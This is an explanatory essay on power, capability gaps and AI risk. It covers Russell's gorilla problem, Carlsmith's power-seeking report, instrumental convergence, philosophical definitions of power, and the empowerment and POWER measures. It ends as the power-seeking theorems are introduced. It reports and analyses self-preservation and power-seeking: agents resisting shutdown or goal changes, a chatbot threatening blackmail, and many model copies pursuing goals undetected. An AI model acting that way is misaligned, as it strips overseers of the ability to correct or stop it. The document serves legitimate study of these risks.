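# Power as the ability to change the world, and why gaps in capability matter for AI risk

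## What is claimed about power, capability gaps and AI risk

Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and on what happens when one party has far more of it than another. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a well-known illustration in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. Emmons, an AI safety researcher, quotes Russell's line that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people can avoid the same position once much more intelligent machines exist.

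Gorillas may forage and climb as well as their ancestors did, but their survival came to depend on decisions in which they have no part because a more capable species appeared. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a magazine article adapted from the book, Russell adds that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. Even so, they survive only because humans let them.

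In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) calls the comparison with chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture, technology and cooperation may explain much of what people attribute to intelligence. People can also control much of how they build AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith draws a weaker conclusion, that intelligent agents can transform their surroundings on a very large scale and that anyone thinking of creating agents much more intelligent than humans should be extremely cautious.

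### The claim in three steps

The general claim is that power is the ability to change the world, that this ability comes from capability, resources and position, and that the wider the gap between two agents, the more danger the weaker one is in.

Carlsmith's short definition of power is "the type of thing that helps a wide variety of agents" to pursue "a wide variety of objectives in a given environment". Money is an example, since it is useful to both a charity and a smuggler. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other agents want or do. This definition always involves other agents, which Carlsmith's need not. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies to AI a related philosophical distinction between power to bring things about and power over somebody else.

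Carlsmith traces power to a loose cluster of human abilities (planning, learning, communicating, cooperating) that people use together with the culture and technology they inherit. The results include the city of Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. Power also depends on access, since a clerk with the key to a safe can do things that a cleverer colleague without it cannot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore treats an AI system's effects as depending on its abilities, its permissions, its users and the safeguards around it.

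The gorilla example illustrates the step from power to danger. Russell presents this step as a conundrum. Human intelligence gives people power over the world and other species. In his account, people will build systems with superhuman intelligence and will have to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. The worry predates modern AI systems. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

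### Agents, goals and misalignment

AI research defines an agent broadly as anything that perceives and acts, and Russell includes corporations, nations and even thermostats. Arguments about power need a narrower definition, in which an agent is a person, organisation, state or AI system that chooses actions to pursue its goals. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to travel to New York, so they buy a flight, double-check the departure time and get up early to pack. Software can also be an agent in this sense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes programs built around a language model. A user supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the program carries it out and revises it as results come in.

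An agent's capability is how well it performs tasks, given the resources and permissions it has. For a self-driving car, that means how reliably it gets its passengers to an address. The address is a goal, and goals can vary separately from capability. As Russell remarks, making the car a better driver will not make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this separation the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whichever goal they liked.

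A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to another goal. If a traveller's final goal is to see a sister in New York, buying a ticket there is an instrumental goal, and the traveller no longer needs the ticket if the sister decides to visit instead.

Misalignment concerns which goals a system has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an AI system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole. Carlsmith uses a narrower sense, in which misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour caused by a problem with the system's objectives. Such behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company, perhaps very competently, than like an employee giving a bad presentation. A trading program that tries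 to make money but loses it by misjudging a share price is incompetent but still aligned.

AI systems have already behaved in ways nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how an early version of a leading chatbot sometimes produced threats, including "I can blackmail you". According to the report, it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow anything worse.

### Why different goals can lead to the same means

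Instrumental convergence connects goals with power. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has an inner drive to do this, but people with all sorts of aims do it because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of those aims.

Bostrom similarly argues that an agent with a goal about the future has a reason to stay in existence, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can usually do more for that goal if it is still around to act. Russell gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee, which cannot fetch it if it is dead. An agent also has a reason to stop others from changing its final goals, since a future self with different goals would not promote the present ones. Carlsmith, following Bostrom and the earlier work of Stephen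 Omohundro, adds that better cognitive abilities, better technology and more resources would also help an agent achieve its goals. All of these increase what the agent can bring about, so later writers often call pursuing them power-seeking.

The argument does not assume that AI systems are ambitious, though the term "power-seeking" suggests it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that manages a company's supply chain. Keeping options open and acquiring resources can help it do this well, so a capable planner might do both without "wanting" power in any human sense. Carlsmith thinks "options-seeking" might be the less misleading term.

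Carlsmith answers the objection that most people are not especially power-hungry by arguing that their circumstances explain much of this. Founding a billion-dollar company is a poor bet for nearly everyone, so few people devote their lives to it, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent seeks depends on how easily it can get it, its goals, and the legal and moral constraints on it.

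Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical hypothesis, and exceptions are easy to imagine. Suppose designers want an AI system to send electricity to two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. The system is misaligned and may do serious harm. If it doesn't also try to acquire more computing resources, for example, or resist removal from the grid, it is not seeking power, and Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous for that reason.

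Some philosophers doubt the hypothesis. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but does not count power among them, and that Thorstad finds the existing mathematical arguments inadequate. Tarsney thinks the hypothesis is at least partly true but may predict rather little, because without knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot say which of its options would give it more power. As Tarsney reconstructs it, the argument for catastrophe also assumes that developers cannot make sure, before they release a system, that training has removed the tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman agent with that tendency would be a catastrophic threat to humanity.

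### The level of capability and the gap

The gorilla comparison is about a capability gap, which is the difference between one agent's capability and another's. An agent's level of capability is what it can do, regardless of what others can do.

If one bricklayer lays 100 bricks an hour and another lays 300, and both double their speed, the ratio between them stays at three to one but the difference grows from 200 bricks an hour to 400. Whether the gap has widened depends on which of these is meant. Both bricklayers have also reached a higher level, and that level, much more than the gap, determines how much wall either could put up in the wrong place before anyone noticed. For the gorillas, the gap mattered more than their own level, which could stay the same while the gap opened.

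Sienicki and Sienicki write a gap of a related kind as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those AI systems do. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap G widens. A widening gap isn't necessarily dangerous, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and a gap that stays constant may have been unsafe all along. For now the formula is shorthand, because neither quantity has an agreed unit.

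That difficulty is general. Russell warns against placing AI systems on a single scale of intelligence, because a search engine has a very good memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but has no memory. Bricks per hour is a convenient measure because it leaves out everything else a bricklayer does.

### Three pairings

A gap always lies between particular agents, and arguments about AI risk involve three different pairs.

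Russell and Carlsmith are mainly concerned with the gap between AI systems and humanity. For Carlsmith, this differs from ordinary technological hazards because the stronger party might actively resist correction, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later, and described the estimate as highly unstable. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains it.

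Another gap is between people who have advanced AI and people who do not. The risk here does not require misalignment, because the stronger party is human and the AI may do exactly what its owners ask. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if only a few people have material control of AI systems, inequality of wealth and power could become the most severe in history. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that AI replacing human workers and feedback loops that open large gaps in capability both push towards concentrated power. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post introducing the profile, mentions small groups commanding large AI workforces and a single developer with a huge advantage over everyone else.

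AI systems may also differ in capability among themselves. The closest thing to an experiment that Carlsmith discusses is a game of hide-and-seek, in which the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get over the walls with a ramp. The hiders, who had no direct use for the ramp, then learned to lock it inside their room first so that the seekers couldn't use it. Carlsmith cautions that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did. The game is evidence that agents can learn to compete for resources nobody rewarded them for holding, but it has little bearing on what a much stronger AI system would do to a weaker one.

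In practice the pairings overlap, because an AI system can be both one party's instrument and a party in its own right. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that certain AI systems already function as centres of power alongside people, states and enterprises. They are describing what the systems do in society, which does not imply consciousness or personhood. The gorilla in their title represents AI itself, sitting in the corner of the room while everyone talks about rules, and is unrelated to Russell's gorilla.

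### What the claim leaves open

A gap in capability concerns what the stronger agent could do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes an AI system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning whether it would use those capabilities to undermine human control. Evidence on propensities remains sparse, and the paper deals mostly with capabilities. A large gap can benefit the weaker side, as most small children are safer because their parents are far more capable than they are. Philosophers who write about domination, the condition of being subject to another's unchecked ability to interfere, would add that such a gap can still be a problem when the stronger agent treats the weaker one well.

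AI could also do great damage without being hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki list badly specified objectives, unexpected behaviour in new situations, human misuse and unsafe institutional incentives as ways this could happen. Russell describes a system that knows its plan will cause people trouble and carries on anyway, because its objective gives that trouble no weight.

Researchers also haven't settled how large a gap has to be before it becomes dangerous. Carlsmith had not heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for the risk, and doubted that one exists. Russell expects no single moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence, because its abilities are so uneven. Chin and colleagues think that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts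 more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If so, the size of an agent's lead could affect what it tries to do as well as whether it succeeds.

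## Power to change things and power over others

"The ability to change the world" is close to John Locke's 1690 definition of power as being "able to make, or able to receive, any change". The political theorist Steven Lukes (2021), in *Power*, finds this slightly too narrow and adds the ability to resist change. A central bank that holds its currency steady through a crisis shows a good deal of power, even if it changes very little.

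Power in this sense is power-to, an agent's ability to bring about a range of outcomes. In politics the word more often means power-over, the ability to get another agent to do something it otherwise would not do. Spinoza, writing in Latin in the 1670s, used *potentia* for the power of things in nature, people included, to exist and act, and *potestas* for the power one person holds over another. English uses one word for both, so a writer can start an argument with the first sense and finish it with the second without anyone noticing.

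### Definitions from Hobbes to Morriss

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defined a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good", which include strength, prudence and eloquence. By this definition, a castaway alone on an island has power if his strength will get him food. The definition leaves out effects that an agent causes without wanting them. Hobbes also wrote, in a passage Lukes quotes, that people seek power to make sure they can satisfy their future desires. This resembles instrumental convergence, since someone who doesn't know what they will want next year still has a reason to gather means now.

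In 1938 the philosopher Bertrand Russell (not the computer scientist Stuart Russell) defined power as "the production of intended effects". Lukes objects that some unintended effects are surely power too. For example, a decision to raise prices or to invest opens and closes opportunities for people the decision-maker has never heard of. But he only counts effects that the decision-maker could have found out about. In his view, a drug company that unknowingly sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers, because it could have discovered the danger, but cigarette companies had no such power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful.

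*The four dimensions of power* (2020) quotes the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Another translation, in Who Rules America's *studying power*, has "even against the resistance of others", which suggests that power need not always meet resistance. Weber's definition fits orders, threats and conquests, but it fits less well what people can do together when nobody opposes them. The philosopher Hannah Arendt instead defined power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005).

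The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but people would think him mentally ill if he took the credit. A policeman who sends cars left at a junction where most would have gone straight ahead really does have power over the drivers. Dahl concluded that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, and turned this into a measure:

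M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

Here w is something A might do, x is a response from B, and each P is the probability of that response given what A does. Suppose a student, Jones, has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if Dahl threatens to fail him. M is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, M is zero, and the request gives Dahl no power over what Jones reads. M can even be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead.

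Dahl's formula for A's power over B depends on A's action, B's response and who B is, but not on A's intentions. Because it is specific to these details, A's total power is hard to calculate. Dahl estimated that he could get ten students to a Friday afternoon exam almost every time, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought that comparing his power with that of the police required an arbitrary choice about how to weigh the two effects, and formal measures of an agent's overall power have to make a similar choice.

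Dahl looked for changes in what B does. Critics replied that the powerful can also keep a complaint off the agenda, so that it never comes to a vote. Lukes went further in 1974 and argued that power can shape what people want, so that they never make the complaint. His best case is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, where US Steel kept pollution from becoming a public issue, largely by doing nothing. Lukes finds it convincing because people presumably don't want to be poisoned, and because similar people in places without such a dominant company did act against pollution.

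In other cases it is much harder to show what people would have wanted if nobody had power over them. People who accept a low position may really believe in the social order that put them there. Lukes looks at what people do when they get a chance to leave it. In India, for example, many Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered a way out of caste. He grants that such evidence is never conclusive.

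Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss define power as ability. Pitkin points out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, to be able, and defines it as "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal". This is the widest of the definitions, and it includes many trivial powers, such as Lukes's power to move currents of air when he speaks. Comparing two agents' overall power therefore requires a judgement about which outcomes matter. In 1974 Lukes rejected definitions like Pitkin's because they obscured conflict between people, but he later accepted one. He now treats power-over, the ability to secure other people's compliance by constraining their choices, as a kind of power-to. Pitkin thinks power-over and power-to are separate concepts and that combining them is a mistake.

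### Power that nobody uses

People can have an ability without using it. A surgeon on holiday can still operate, and a judge who has never passed a death sentence may still be able to pass one. Morriss named two errors that come from forgetting this, and Lukes traces the distinction behind them to the philosopher Anthony Kenny.

The exercise fallacy is the mistake of equating power with its use. Lukes accuses Dahl and other political scientists of it because, in their studies of decision-making, they treated being powerful as winning. By that measure, someone whom nobody dares to challenge would seem powerless, because they would have no victories to count. An inspector would make the same mistake by concluding that an AI system cannot do something because it has never done it.

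The vehicle fallacy equates power with the resources behind it, such as money, status or weapons. Lukes's examples are Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United States could not get what it wanted despite its military superiority. *Power and Foreign Policy* (Nye, 2011) finds that many analysts of international relations confuse definitions based on resources with definitions based on relationships. Dahl kept the two apart by calling resources the "base" of power. The base is inert. For example, a president's right to veto bills changes nothing in Congress until the president uses it or members expect him to.

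Resources may still be a better guide to power than Morriss allows. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that equating power with resources is not a fallacy as long as one measures them relative to what other people have. The power of money, for instance, depends on how it is distributed. A family with the only tractor in a valley can lose much of its influence when the neighbours buy tractors too, even though its own still works. Similarly, counting one laboratory's computer chips would be a poor measure of its power without knowing how many others have.

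Morriss gives three reasons to care about abilities that people may never use. The first is practical: people need to know what others could do to them or for them, including under pressure or in unexpected circumstances. The second is moral: people need to know who could have prevented a disaster, since someone who had no power to prevent it has an excuse. The third is evaluative: people may want to judge a society by how much its members can do, or by how free they are from other people's power. Morriss insists that these are different standards, because a person can be powerless without being in anybody's power.

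The sociologist Bruno Latour wanted to abandon the notion of power because it names something that still needs explaining, namely why other people obey. Lukes compares this kind of objection to Molière's joke about the doctor who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". The objection matters little for prediction, since a bank needs to know who can open the vault whether or not that knowledge explains any robbery. It matters more for arguments about AI. If power means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others do, as Stuart Russell defines it, then the more powerful party gets its way by definition. An argument about AI therefore has to show where a system's ability would come from, rather than only restate the definition.

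### The dam operator

Suppose a dam operator opens the gates during a storm to protect the dam wall, and the water floods a street she had forgotten about in the town downstream. Bertrand Russell's definition of power counts saving the wall but not the flood, because she didn't intend the flood. Lukes's definition counts the flood too, because she could have foreseen it by looking at a map.

Read strictly, Dahl's measure gives the stranger answer that she has power over the residents who flee but none over those she kills. If residents run from their houses when the gates open, and would otherwise have stayed in bed, M is high whatever she intended. Residents who drown in their sleep have not done anything for M to measure. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar avoids this result by treating a direct effect on how well someone's life goes as power over them. On this view,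 breaking a man's arm is an exercise of power over him even if the attacker wants nothing else from him. Any account of AI catastrophe needs a provision like this, or needs to rely on power-to, because a system could do enormous damage without getting anyone to obey it.

Now suppose she never floods anything. The town council plans to halve her pay, remembers that she controls the gates, and drops the idea. She never hears about it. Under Bertrand Russell's definition, she has no power here, since she has produced no intended effect. Under Dahl's formula she could have some, because the probability that the council would give in to a threat can be high even if she never makes one. But Dahl also required A's action to come before B's response, and she has not acted. Lukes calls this inactive power and thinks it is greater than active power, because it requires nothing of its holder. His example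 is journalists censoring themselves under authoritarian regimes. He adds that people can misjudge what a powerful person would do, so the council may be afraid of someone who would never flood them. Philip Pettit's account of domination starts from this kind of unchecked ability.

Finally, suppose she cannot move the gates herself but orders a crew of four to do it, and one morning they refuse. The dam is just as high and she still has her title, but she can no longer flood the town. Measuring her power by the volume of water behind the wall would be the vehicle error. Lukes would say that her ability was context-bound, meaning that it existed only under particular conditions, and that she would have had more power if she could have flooded the town even during a strike.

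Philosophers disagree about what the crew's role implies. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) describes two rival traditions, one that reduces all social power to power-over and one that starts from the power to effect outcomes. Abizadeh's own proposal, as Kolodny (2023) restates it in *Partners and Patients*, is that a full description of someone's power names the outcome, the agents who help and the agents despite whom it comes about. The operator can flood the town with the help of her crew and despite the residents. In *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, Pansardi (2011) argues that power-to also refers to social relations, so the two are aspects of a single concept. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, agrees that people depend on one another but thinks this is a fact about the world that doesn't change the concept of ability. The dam example supports Morriss on this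 point. If an engineer replaced the crew with an electric motor, the operator would no longer depend on anyone at the gates, but "able to flood the town" would still mean the same thing.

The motor is also the part of the example closest to AI. Much of the power that people hold over others has depended on crews, clerks and soldiers who could refuse to cooperate. Automation can make their cooperation unnecessary.

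### How AI gives power over people

Lazar accepts that AI increases power-to, but unevenly, since the people with access to it are mostly well off already. He also thinks language models might help people who cannot afford professional advice. In his view, theories of fair distribution can deal with how power-to is shared, and more power to do harmless things is generally good. He concentrates on power-over, which raises questions of its own.

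In his account, Alice can have power over Bob by affecting his prospects, his options, or his beliefs and desires. AI systems are already used in all three ways. Courts use them to inform bail decisions, which directly affect a defendant's prospects. Copyright software removes the option of copying a film, and Meta put a four-foot boundary around each avatar in its virtual world Horizons so that users could not assault one another. Social media companies use algorithms to decide whose speech to amplify, which affects what their users believe.

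Lazar measures power over others by its degree (how much A can affect B), its scope (how much of B's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people A has power over). Even a slight degree of power can matter a great deal when it reaches many people. Someone who can shift each voter's chance of backing a candidate by a fraction of a percent has almost no power over any one voter, but could decide a close election.

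The power usually belongs to the people who built or installed the system, and a program that applies fixed rules is only their tool. Lazar thinks a system very likely has power itself if it can substantially affect someone, could act otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He considers dialogue systems such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples. His own criteria leave this open to question, because he also describes companies governing their users by making these systems refuse certain requests, and to that extent at least the power belongs to the company.

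His focus on power-over is better suited to analyzing bail decisions and news feeds than catastrophes. A system that can help design a dangerous virus has an alarming power-to even before it has power over anyone. The claim that more ability is generally good therefore depends heavily on the qualifier "harmless".

### Dominance, bargaining and getting things done

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, divides power differently, using stories about three people. One is Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, who headed a vast hierarchy. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than their own. Wentworth calls Zhu Di's kind of power dominance, and takes this exchange as a sign that it did not convert well into bargaining power.

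Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power, which is the ability to get things from others in trade. In 2012, Facebook paid $1 billion for Instagram, which had 13 employees. Systrom became rich without ever commanding many people. Wentworth argues that in a large economy this kind of power reduces to a single quantity, roughly money, because almost everything has a price.

During a smallpox outbreak in 1774, the English dairy farmer Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a milder disease that he had reason to think would protect them. Edward Jenner made the method famous about 20 years later. Louis XV of France, who had both authority and wealth, died of smallpox, also in 1774. An emperor could not have ordered this protection, nor could a billionaire simply have bought it, because most people could not tell the real method from the many fakes.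 The power to change things has no single scale, since knowing how to prevent smallpox does not help anyone prove a theorem. Wentworth suggests, however, that skill at problems nobody yet understands might be general enough to come close to one.

Wentworth thinks that people who imagine an AI system taking over the world mostly imagine dominance. He regards dominance as a fairly simple trick that evolved to avoid damaging fights among animals of limited intelligence, and he expects advanced AI to rely much more on bargaining and on directly getting things done. One reader replied that he had this backwards, arguing that dominance underlies defence, law and taxation, which will still matter when agents are more intelligent, while insights like Jesty's will no longer be scarce once intelligence is cheap.

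Wentworth's stories show that the three can exist separately, but they don't establish which one an AI system would use. Even if dominance began as an instinct, a system without that instinct could exploit it in people, just as a sheepdog's owner uses instincts he doesn't share. A system that gained a position in an existing chain of command could also give orders that people are in the habit of following.

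### Intelligence, authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person who asked replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

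One could define intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts. Patel observes that the most powerful people are not the best at this, and guesses that extreme power may correlate with it even less than with height. Games like Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning because their designers isolated that skill. He argues that power in the real world comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and it gives the president a great deal of authority. AI developers are mostly training their systems to do economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that this ability has much to do with power. He accepts that an AI system could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

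Patel thinks intelligence gives more of an advantage to groups than to individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while national IQ is strongly correlated with how well nations do. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, and does not expect a single AI system to outthink the world.

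A commenter on the essay replied that AI systems don't share Trevithick's limits, because developers can run as many copies of a model as they have computing power for. Thousands of nearly identical copies, all much more capable than people and pursuing the same goals, might achieve them in ways that humans could hardly prevent or even detect. Among humans, different people have the technical knowledge, the social skill and the authority, so power tends to go to whoever can direct the others. For example, a president may have no idea what a great physicist could do with the labour he commands, and the physicist may be hopeless at politics. The commenter thinks one AI system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's, and have thousands of copies to carry out its plans.

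Patel's examples show that intelligence is a poor proxy for power over others among individual humans who live under the same institutions. They also show that it is circular to define intelligence as success and then conclude that the intelligent will succeed. They are weaker evidence about much larger gaps in intelligence, because the physicists and presidents he compares differ far less from one another than people differ from gorillas. People did not need the gorillas' trust to clear their forests. Patel himself also says that a country full of capable people became powerful, which is close to what the commenter claims about a population of copies.

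The reply may be wrong to assume that copies of a model share a goal that lasts beyond the task each one has been given, and nearly identical agents can still fail to coordinate if they see different things. The commenter also says the argument applies only if the systems have opportunities to act in the physical world. At first, people would own the computers and control the permissions, so the copies would depend on them, like the dam operator whose crew can refuse. That dependence would shrink as people connected the copies to factories, laboratories and bank accounts, whether out of trust or because their competitors already had.

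## Calculating how much power one agent has

Dahl could estimate his power over one student's holiday reading, but he had no principled way to combine it with his other powers into a total. Researchers in AI and decision theory have since tried to calculate an agent's overall power-to. They start from a description of the agent's situation: the states the world could be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens next, regardless of its goals. POWER averages the agent's best possible results over many goals. Tarsney compares the ranges of outcomes that two situations offer, and finds that some pairs cannot be ranked.

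### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It formalizes, in the words of *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), "how much causal influence an agent has on the world it can perceive". Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, give the formula as:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), taking the maximum over p(a | s)

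Here s is the current state, A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state a fixed number of steps later, and p(a | s) is how often the agent picks each action. I stands for mutual information, which here is the amount by which knowing the agent's action reduces an observer's uncertainty about S′. This reduction is the action's influence, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

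Suppose an agent on a 3×3 grid can move up, down, left or right or stay put, and moving into the outer wall leaves it in place. From the centre, the five moves lead to five different cells. If the agent picks each move equally often, an observer who hasn't seen the move has log2 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the next cell. Seeing the move removes all of that uncertainty, so the centre's empowerment is 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, which leaves three different results and an empowerment of log2 3 = 1.58 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach.

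Taking the maximum in the formula matters when the agent is in the corner. If the agent chose evenly among all five moves, it would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. The mutual information reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when the agent chooses its moves so that each of the three results is equally likely.

Randomness lowers empowerment even if the agent can still reach just as many cells. If the floor is so slippery that half of all moves from the centre land on one of the five cells at random, empowerment there falls from 2.32 bits to 0.55. If every move from the centre lands at random, empowerment there is zero.

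The calculation requires choosing how many moves ahead to look. With two moves, an agent can reach all nine cells from the centre (3.17 bits) but only six from a corner (2.58 bits). With four moves, it can reach all nine from anywhere, so the corner is no longer a disadvantage. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) object that the choice is arbitrary. They construct a small world in which a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of moves is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as that number grows.

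Whoever does the calculation also has to decide which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the formula as a "sensor", which selects the features of the world that the agent seeks to control. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot detect where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. In the same way, the dam operator's ability to cause a flood would add nothing to her empowerment if her instruments covered only the dam.

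Empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so it doesn't reflect how much the results matter to anyone. A prisoner who can paint his cell any of 1,000 colours has almost 10 bits of empowerment, while a prisoner who can only choose between staying and walking free has 1 bit.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues proposed POWER as a better measure. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and represent each goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The calculation also needs a probability distribution over reward functions and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The formula is:

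POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could expect from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into a typical reward per step. For example, an agent that receives the same reward r at every future step has a total of rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives r. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

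The simplest case is an agent that can go straight to any one of k states and stay there. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For each reward function the agent picks the best state, so its POWER is the expected maximum of k random numbers. The maximum is below x only if all k numbers are, which has probability x^k. Integrating 1 − x^k from 0 to 1 gives the average maximum:

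POWER = k / (k + 1)

POWER is 1/2 with one available state, 2/3 with two and 9/10 with nine. If the agent on the grid has one move and must then stay where it lands, its POWER is 5/6 at the centre and 3/4 in a corner. The centre's advantage is about 11 percent by this measure, but nearly 50 percent by empowerment. Each extra option adds less POWER than the one before, because an eleventh option is rarely much better than the best of the first ten.

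Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER for agents that keep moving around grids and mazes. Agents that cared mostly about immediate rewards had about the same POWER at every junction of a maze, and less at dead ends. For far-sighted agents, POWER was highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze, from which no possible goal was very far away.

But these differences may be small. The colours in Harris's animation run from the lowest to the highest value in each frame, so they show which cells rank highest but not by how much. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step between two states in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. The centre and corner of the 3×3 grid are two steps apart, so for an agent with γ = 0.99 their POWER can differ by no more than 0.02. A patient agent can lose much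 more POWER from changes it cannot undo, such as being shut down.

A reader of Harris's post pointed out that people close off options throughout their lives, so babies would score higher than adults on a measure of power based on options. Harris agreed. The problem arises partly because POWER assumes that an agent always makes the best possible choices. Turner and colleagues note that some series of actions would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win.

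One answer is a variant of POWER that uses the best plan the agent actually knows. Imagine a world with five possible final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach only the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that knows the whole world scores 5/6. All three start from the same place and differ only in what they know. Ordinary POWER would give them the same score, so it measures an agent's position more than its capability.

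### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues used POWER to study instrumental convergence. Their theorems concern what an optimal agent would do for most reward functions in a given environment.

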